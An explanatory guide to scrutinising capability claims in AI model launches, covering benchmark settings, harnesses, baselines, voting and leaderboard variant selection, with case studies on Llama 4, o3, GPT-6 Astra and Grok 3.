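# How to check, report and correct capability claims in AI model launches

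## What a launch announcement claims and how its numbers are made

When an AI company releases a new model, it publishes an announcement that describes what the model can do. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and code and can then answer questions, write software or operate a computer. A launch claim is any statement about such abilities in the announcement or in the charts, tables, videos and documents that accompany it. Many people act on these claims. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists engineers, regulators, journalists and people choosing a model to deploy among those who rely on test scores. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that most scores for leading models come from their developers, and that independent checks follow weeks to months after release.

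### The parts of an announcement

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 3 September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, has a typical opening. In the headline sentence, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means that a model does what its developers and users intend. In the next paragraph, OpenAI claims more specifically that Astra is "state-of-the-art" (ahead of all existing models) in six fields and has near-perfect scores on three benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One of the three, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Anthropic similarly launched its Claude Fable 5 model as "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks".

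The middle of the page describes the model's abilities one by one, with demonstrations, customer quotations and usually charts. The quotations are weak evidence. OpenAI chose them, and two of the strongest rely on tests that outsiders can't see. The trading firm Jane Street and Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, both report state-of-the-art results on internal benchmarks without giving figures.

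The nine results tables come near the end. They have forty rows in total and six columns, for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. More than half of the 160 cells for rival companies' models contain only a dash, and thirteen rows have no rival figures. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it left two Claude models out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions, but most of the other dashes have no explanation. The tables also include results that the opening leaves out. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

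The sentence directly under the tables, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort," applies to every number above it. The seventeen footnotes that follow contain conditions a reader needs before comparing two scores. For example, Astra received extra instructions on one coding benchmark, and some scores in the Fable columns belong to Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. A careful reader can learn a lot from the tables, the notes and the benchmark makers' own pages. On launch day, Willison (2026) pointed out in his blog post *GPT‑6 Astra* that most of the scores were OpenAI's own, that a rival's result was missing on one benchmark, and that Astra trailed Fable 5.1 on an outside index.

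A launch also includes a system card and a correction log, which are separate from the announcement page. The system card is the developer's document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. The card begins with the correction log, a dated public list of what changed in a published claim and why. OpenAI revised Astra's results on the medical test HealthBench in the 22 September entry because of a misconfiguration.

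The other part is the livestream, video or press briefing, where spoken remarks have no footnotes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* describes a video in which Astra turns a yellow circle into a 3D game in response to voice commands. At a briefing, reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work. He answered, "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

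### From test run to headline

Producing a headline score takes about eight steps, and a choice at any of them can change the figure. For example, Astra's result on FrontierMath Tier 4 is 97.6% in the table and 98% in the opening paragraph.

The developer begins by choosing a benchmark. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 26 different public coding benchmarks in 39 releases by six companies over one year. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Keeping the other 41 private guards against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which would let the model answer from memory. For the same reason, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities no more than three months old. Astra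 scored 39.0% on it, against 100% on the original. The gap does not prove contamination, since OpenAI notes that some of the new vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

A held-out set protects better because it consists of questions or answers that even the developer cannot see. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. In the earlier version of Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Contamination would instead raise the score on the problems OpenAI had, but with so few problems the difference was not statistically significant.

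Training produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the one tested may differ from the one sold.

The tester then runs the model in a harness, the software that sets its tools, memory and instructions during a test. Epoch's harness for FrontierMath lets a model run Python code and cuts it off at one million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A harness can change a score greatly. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's harness and 62.7% in the standard one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent's score as a joint result of model and harness. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. For example, OpenAI lifted a six-hour time limit on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym.

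The tester also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model may reason before it answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests with Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Each company defines its own labels, so they may not stand for equal amounts of reasoning.

A model's output varies from run to run, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs and eight different problems across both, so its pass@2 was 17%. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Under cons@k,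 the model answers k times and only its most common answer is graded. If five attempts give 12, 7, 12, 9 and 12, the graded answer is 12. A customer who needs reliability may care more about the chance that every attempt succeeds. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will complete three trials in a row only about 42% of the time.

A grader marks the model's output. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a correct answer earns one point. Free-text answers need a judge, and OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to judge the Claude models' answers on HealthBench Professional.

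On a 41-problem test, each problem is worth 2.4 points, so 40 right answers score 97.6%. A score also has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation. If the problems are treated as a random sample, the standard error is about √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share answered correctly and n is the number of problems. Claude Opus 5's 73.2% corresponds to 30 of 41 problems, which gives a standard error of nearly seven points.

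Finally, the company chooses which figure to print and what to compare it with, then draws the table or chart. "Maximum at any effort" means that each Astra cell shows the best result among the effort levels OpenAI tried. The comparison figure, called the baseline, is the result of a rival model, an earlier model or humans. The closest baseline to Astra's 97.6% is 87.8%, scored by two Claude models, a gap of four problems. Occasionally a baseline comes from an independent reproduction, which is a rerun of a developer's test by a group the developer does not control. For example, OpenAI took a Claude score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld from a rerun by the benchmark's authors.

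OpenAI rounds 97.6% to 98% in the opening paragraph and adds that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that the test can register little further improvement. News stories start from that paragraph. On launch day, Fortune (2026) printed Astra's ExploitBench score next to Sol's 78.5%, and The Next Web later acknowledged that its own launch story had reported Astra's best-known score without mentioning the harness.

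### Four kinds of fault

People who call a launch claim misleading may mean any of four things. The simplest is that the number is wrong, meaning that a properly run test would have produced a different one. The HealthBench values that OpenAI corrected in September are an example.

A selective comparison favours one model through its choice of tests, rivals or settings, though every figure may be right. *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication as common among developers, and adds that outside researchers have reported lower scores than the developers did on some benchmarks. Omissions are hard to notice because readers have to know what to look for. TechRepublic, for example, noticed that the Astra launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economically useful work.

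A chart or table can mislead even when its numbers are correct. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, Astra scored 91.5% and Sol 90.4%. OpenAI printed these scores in a table, which doesn't exaggerate the 1.1-point gap. A bar chart with an axis starting at 90% would make Astra's bar almost four times as tall as Sol's.

The last fault is a conclusion that the evidence does not support, which is often a claim to be "state of the art". Oh (2026) argues in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that readers may take the phrase to imply four things: a better average, a gap large enough to matter, wins on most tasks, and a ranking that survives small changes to the test. Current practice verifies only the average. Oh tested the other three on ten public leaderboards. A lead failed a test if the average gap was no more than 0.2 times the spread of the task-by-task gaps, if the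 leader won on no more than 60% of tasks, or if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse the order. More than half of the comparisons among top models failed at least one test.

OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Averaged over the six rows of its coding table (one of them an index, not a percentage), Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by 63.5 to 58.4, and the lead passes Oh's tests of size and stability. But Astra wins only three of the six rows. Fable 5 is ahead on the other three, by less than half a point each time, and Claude Opus 5 is also ahead on two of those. The table would support the milder claim that Astra is ahead of every listed rival on two of the tests and about level with the best of them on the rest.

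None of these faults by itself shows an intent to deceive, because a misconfigured test, a hurried chart and a deliberate trick can look the same. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, criticises Anthropic's launch page for Claude Opus 5.5 because outsiders cannot check the answer it gives, but makes clear that the complaint is not about dishonesty. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far capability claims in academic papers are from the actual frontier, likewise does not judge the authors' good faith. Branford and Kraft are much harsher on the industry, but they also concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove. Proof of intent has to come from another source, such as an insider. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different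 models used for different benchmarks.

### Pressures on launch day

Companies have strong reasons to publish the highest figure they can defend, and little time to check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, writes that a top place on a leaderboard can win customers and help to hire engineers, and that OpenAI wants to be seen as having the best models before a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Competition adds to the time pressure. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the week of the Astra launch. The 39 releases in the *SLR-Eval* count average about one every nine days.

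At OpenAI, according to Forlini, separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told her that the checkpoint, harness and grading are typically still changing in the final days before launch, so he was not surprised that OpenAI revised several Astra figures around the launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were less charitable, noting that a company can rerun tests very quickly under different conditions and that the higher score is better for its marketing.

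### The order of the checks

Someone with a launch claim to judge can take the checks in this order:

1. Find out which model ran, in which harness, at what reasoning effort and with how many attempts.
2. See whether the rival models or people in the comparison worked under the same conditions.
3. Compare the chart with the numbers, and the gap with the standard error.
4. Examine the benchmark itself for wrong answers, contamination and a poor match with the claim.
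5. For a demonstration or a discovery, establish how much of the work the model did.
6. Look for an independent reproduction.

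## Finding out which model was tested and with what settings

A benchmark score applies only to the model version tested and the settings used. Launch pages usually give just a model name, which can cover several versions. The first step is to check whether the version tested is the one on sale, and the next is to list the settings. These details were central to well-known disputes over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

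### The procedure

1. Copy the exact name of the tested version, including any date or word such as "experimental". Look for that name on the developer's download page or in the price list of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. If it is missing, customers may not be able to get the model that earned the score.
2. Find out whose harness ran the test, and whether every model in the comparison ran in the same one.
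3. List the tools the model had, such as web search or the ability to run code.
4. Find out what the model could remember. In a task with many steps, a harness may keep the model's earlier reasoning, summarise it or throw it away.
5. Note the reasoning effort and any limit on time, turns or tokens.
6. Note which safeguards the tester switched off.

Anything the developer does not state should go down as unknown.

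A reader can fill in much of this list from the notes on the Astra launch page. OpenAI uses "GPT-5.6 Sol" to mean the version in its API, in its coding agent Codex and in ChatGPT Work. People who use ordinary ChatGPT chat get a slightly different version. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through the API, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ. The row names for two tests show that models could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam but not on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen.

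The effort level is harder to identify. A score labelled "maximum at any effort" doesn't show which level produced it, and customers may not be able to choose that level. OpenAI has given two figures for Sol on the newer version of ExploitBench, 5.5% and 11.5%. It attributes the lower figure to a 300-turn limit that customers would not face, but The Next Web reports that the higher one came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol.

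Running a model at high effort can also leave a test unfinished. In *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, describes a high-effort run of OpenAI's o4-mini. The model returned answers to only 29 of 100 tasks and got 89% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would cut the score to about 26%. ARC Prize asked readers not to report the result.

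Whether safeguards were on during a test affects what its score can be used for. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench without its production safeguards, while the version it launched refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. The 100% score helps show what could happen if the safeguards failed, but it is a poor guide to what a customer will get. On OpenAI's own test of unsafe computer use, where lower is better, the models on their own scored 2.4% (Astra, the new model) and 22.0% (Sol). With Auto-review, a safeguard that Codex users normally have, they scored 1.8% and 4.3%. Astra's advantage therefore shrinks from 19.6 points to 2.5 when the test setup is closer to the product.

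### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. In the launch post, which Willison quotes, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, cited "an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on LMArena. LMArena (earlier Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings on a scale like that used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. The score of 1417 put Maverick second, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

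Testers soon noticed that the model on LMArena was not the one they had downloaded. Meta had labelled it correctly, as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, it did not mention that the results differed from those of the freely available model. A reader following the first step above would not have found the experimental version on the download page.

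LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, promised to test the downloadable version and said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that the model had been customised to please human voters. The published contests support that description. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth.

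By 12 April the released version of Maverick was listed separately and ranked 32nd, thirty places below the other version. The gap is good evidence that the two versions were not interchangeable, but weaker evidence about how useful the released model was, because score differences on the site were often small and some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic.

Meta's replies dealt mostly with other matters. It told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions, and heise notes that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised ones. Al-Dahle denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users saw to hosting services that had not yet set the model up properly. That could explain why the released model did badly on some sites in its first days, but not why Meta advertised another model's score.

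Yann LeCun told the Financial Times as he was leaving Meta that the company had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His remark matches what was already public about LMArena, but it also extends the accusation to Meta's other scores, where it is the account of one senior insider.

LMArena had promised to tighten its policy, and its current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include a form of the version check. A provider that wants a leaderboard score at launch, before the model is available elsewhere, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The provider must also keep the model accessible for at least 30 days. Under these rules, Meta would have had to release the experimental version to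 keep its score of 1417 on the leaderboard.

### How many versions the developer tried

Even when the tested and released models are identical, the developer may have tried many others first. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this on LMArena using data on about two million contests, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. To count unreleased models, they collected another 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the models' answers to questions about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google, seven from Amazon, two from OpenAI and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for image tasks, bringing its total to 43.

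Providers could see each variant's rating and publish only the best. A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck, and the highest of several estimates will on average be too high. Singh and colleagues write this as E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ], where β̂ₖ is the estimated skill of variant k and n is at least two. The size of the effect is less certain. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the best of ten lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of twenty about 1.9. The two figures therefore imply very different spreads between variants, with standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points.

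In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily and that the result has nothing to do with real Arena scores. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model. It adds that this advantage fades as new votes come in after release.

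Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from their own company, Cohere. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so LMArena is right that the gap is ordinary noise. But a provider that can withdraw one copy can keep the one that scored higher by chance, at least until new votes correct its rating.

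In a second trial, two variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the variants. LMArena regards helping providers find their best model as a service, and if the provider then releases the winner, users get the model that voters preferred. But voters' preferences are a narrow thing to optimize for, and a developer that tries 27 versions on the same audience may select for traits like Llama 4's emoticons.

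The two sides also disagree about whether the private testing was secret. Singh and colleagues say the policy was undisclosed and benefited a few favoured companies. LMArena replies that the policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that then ran the site, published rules that let providers test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately, along with a sample of the votes. But LMArena also promises in its response to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording was unclear.

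Cohere's researchers disclose that the company competes on the leaderboard. The paper's count of private variants includes four from Cohere's own experiments for the study. LMArena, which was defending its own product, says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Providers also collect data during testing, and Singh and colleagues examined the effect of training on such data. When they trained a model with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena notes that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena questions helps with similar questions, but it does not measure the gain in Arena rating.

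Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply didn't address what interested him most, the unpublished scores of the rejected variants. The paper recommended publishing every score and limiting each provider to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena still lets providers test multiple variants privately. It marks a score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after release. This helps correct for variants that scored well by luck, but it doesn't show how many variants the provider tested. Readers can wait until the score is no longer preliminary and ask the developer how many versions it tried.

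### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December 2024, months before releasing it. The model scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a math benchmark on which earlier models had solved no more than 2% of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 and got about 10%.

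The gap had at least four possible reasons. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes three from Epoch. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing time, or run a different set of problems (180 from November 2024 instead of Epoch's 290 from February 2025). ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before release, gave the fourth, saying that the public o3 was "a different model", tuned for chat and product use.

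OpenAI's remarks fit the explanations about computing time and version. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had attributed the result of over 25% to "aggressive" use of computing power during the test. OpenAI later described the released model as tuned for speed.

The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set of 290 problems included all 180, the same model in the same harness would have scored about 15% even if it had failed every new problem. No one can tell from the published figures how much of the gap came from the model, the harness or the computing time, because all three may have changed at once.

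A similar gap had appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares the 32% OpenAI reported, using a Python tool and high reasoning effort, with 11% in Epoch's harness, also at high effort. Epoch offered the same three explanations but said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods, so an ordinary reader probably couldn't work out how OpenAI got its score either.

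None of this makes the December figure false. OpenAI's results at the time included a lower score that matched Epoch's later finding. The mistake was to expect the released product to solve a quarter of FrontierMath. In December 2024, a reader filling in the list would have written "unreleased" for the version, "OpenAI's own" for the harness and "very high, amount unknown" for the effort. That is too little information to predict how the eventual product would perform.

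### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The Astra case is easier to analyse because an outside organisation ran the same model under both sets of conditions and published the results. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so the model loses points for unnecessary actions as well as for failing.

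ARC Prize used two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses memory features of the developer's API. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and applies compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are all for the semi-private set. ARC Prize does not publish the games in this set but has to send them to the developers' servers during a test.

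| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

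In the standard harness, Astra's score depends heavily on reasoning effort, though it did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the adapter, effort hardly affects the score. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter than in its best standard run. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, so Astra's higher score did not come from a bigger computing budget, as o3's may have. Small differences within a column deserve little weight because ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each configuration only once.

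OpenAI's launch table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two lower scores came from the standard harness. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI says that it used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI does not mention in the footnote that the other two models ran without those changes. A reader could learn from it how Astra got its score and still mistake the row for a like-for-like comparison.

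The printed gap between Astra and Sol is 92.1 points. In the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gap of 54.9 points. Astra gained the other 37.2 points from the change of harness. Without that change, its score would still have been about eight times Sol's.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 ran on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short. The closest comparison is therefore between Opus 5's 30.2% and Astra's 54.8% from a run also labelled high effort.

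Effort levels also vary within OpenAI's own claims about Astra. The 99.9% figure comes from the high setting. The launch page also quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the run at max effort, which also used the adapter and scored 98.6%.

### Why two settings matter so much

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness five weeks before the Astra launch. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers examined Sol's attempts after it scored poorly and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness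 also dropped the oldest messages, and Sol began to lose the record of its moves.

OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. Sol's score on the public set of 25 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about one-sixth as many output tokens.

These percentages are for the public games, while the 7.8% in the launch table is for the semi-private ones. The same model in the standard harness therefore has two correct scores, 13.3% and 7.8%. There is no simple way to convert scores between the sets. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder and scores should be higher on the semi-private set, but Sol scored lower on it.

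People still often compare scores on the public games with scores on the semi-private set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets Sol's 38.3% on the public games against Opus 5's official 30.2% on the semi-private set, so both the games and the harness differ. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software project Strands Agents, makes a similar comparison. Opus 5 scored 99.95% on 25 games with a harness that let it search a log of the game and write its own scripts. The project credits the harness with the whole improvement over the official 30.16%. Tools that powerful probably did account for most of it, but a fair test would run the standard harness on the same 25 games.

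The published results don't include Sol's score on the semi-private set with the two settings switched on. Without that score, nobody can say how far Astra improved on Sol when both have the memory that OpenAI recommends.

### A common harness or the developer's own

ARC Prize originally argued for a common harness so that the benchmark would measure the model's intelligence and not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University that supports this argument. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The builders had in effect solved part of the first game for the model.

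That result counts against harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. It counts less against OpenAI's two settings, which are general memory features that any developer can use in any application. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet drew the same distinction in his response to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to all API users.

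OpenAI argues that the standard harness tests its models in a way that few people should use them. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and both ChatGPT and Codex work that way. A harness that discards the reasoning nominally treats every model the same, but it does more harm to models that depend on that reasoning. The Decoder adds that ARC Prize may have been using an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the common harness also didn't let the two companies' models do the same things.

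There is still a good reason not to let each developer choose its own test conditions. OpenAI investigated the harness because Sol's score was surprisingly low, and a company has much less incentive to investigate a setting that makes its model look good. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

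ARC Prize now publishes both results, each labeled with the harness used, because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under identical minimal conditions, and ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize separates both from a third kind of test, in which Astra could also write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games, and ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such help.

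The adapter score is more relevant to someone building a product on Astra, if the product uses the same settings. OpenAI advises developers to switch from its older Chat Completions interface to the newer Responses API, retain reasoning and use compaction. Software that does none of this may perform closer to the score in the standard column. Someone choosing between companies can get a fair comparison from either kind of harness, but only if every model in the row ran in the same kind.

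The distinction is easy to miss even on ARC Prize's own site. The overview in ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, so GPT-6's 99.95% from the adapter appears in the same column as GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the standard harness. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 reached 100% in that column, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Before comparing any of these with an older score, a reader should check the harness on each model's own page.

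## Checking the comparison with rival models and with people

A launch score impresses readers mainly by comparison with the baseline, the number printed beside it. The company announcing the model chooses the baseline and often produces it too, so readers should question it as closely as the new model's own score.

### Questions to ask of a baseline

1. Who is missing? List the strongest models on sale that day with the help of an outside index, and look for each one in the table.
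2. Who ran the rival's test? The figure may come from the rival's own launch, from the benchmark's makers or from the company that hopes to beat it.
3. Did every model get the same number of attempts and the same prompt?
4. Is the rival current? Check whether its developer has released a newer version, and whether customers can buy the new model yet.
5. Who are the humans? Find out how many people took part, how the testers chose them, and whether they took the same test as the model.

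An empty cell in a comparison table should count as unknown. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares Indian models with the global leaders using only published scores. When a score was missing, Agarwal and Jain could not tell from the public record whether the developer had never run the test, had run it and kept the result private, had left it out for strategic reasons or had thought it did not apply.

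### Grok 3 on AIME 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 in February 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the model scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The exam is a contest for strong school students with two papers of 15 problems each, so 93.3% means 28 right out of 30. It had come out only a week earlier, which left little time for the problems to get into Grok's training data.

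xAI stated in the same sentence that the score was cons@64, a vote over 64 answers to each problem. The score that xAI compared it with, for OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort, came from single attempts. Data Phoenix traces that figure to MathArena, a site that tests models on recent mathematics contests, and gives the single-attempt scores for both Grok models.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
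|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

With one attempt each, o3-mini scores higher than Grok 3, the reverse of the order xAI advertised. These figures don't show which model would score higher under voting, because o3-mini's voting score is missing. To match Grok 3's voting score, o3-mini would need two more correct answers than it got with one attempt.

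The companies' staff argued about it publicly on 20 February. Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of cheating and wrote that "o3-mini is better in every eval", according to LatestLY (2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used."

Babuschkin was right about the style of the chart. OpenAI had launched o3-mini with a chart of AIME 2024 scores in which shaded regions showed the results of a majority vote over 64 samples. *OpenAI's o3*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, quotes the same convention from OpenAI's first post about o1 and remarks that readers commonly missed it. But Data Phoenix points out that OpenAI was showing that o3-mini on one attempt beat the older o1 even when o1 had the benefit of the vote. xAI's chart gave that benefit to the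 model xAI was selling.

Power's claim about "every eval" is also hard to judge. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the Grok 3 reasoning models beat o3-mini (high) in mathematics (AIME 2024), science (GPQA) and coding (LiveCodeBench), but they used a large, unspecified amount of computation, so readers can't tell whether the test conditions were equal.

Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* counted four language-model evaluations in the Grok 3 launch, where comparable launches showed 10 to 20. It also noted that the scores OpenAI had already announced for the full o3 were clearly higher than Grok 3's. xAI could fairly answer that nobody could buy o3 yet. That week, it could claim to have the best model available, but not the best model anyone had shown.

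### How voting raises a score

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.6 points on one attempt. Now suppose it answers 64 times independently, and we grade only its most common answer.

The vote is least likely to pick the right answer when all the wrong attempts give the same answer. The right answer then needs at least 33 of the 64 votes to win outright. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the probability of that is the sum of C(64,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(64−k) for k from 33 to 64, or about 93%. There is another 2.7% chance of a 32–32 tie. If a coin toss settles ties, a question with an expected score of 0.6 on one attempt therefore has an expected score of about 0.95 with the vote.

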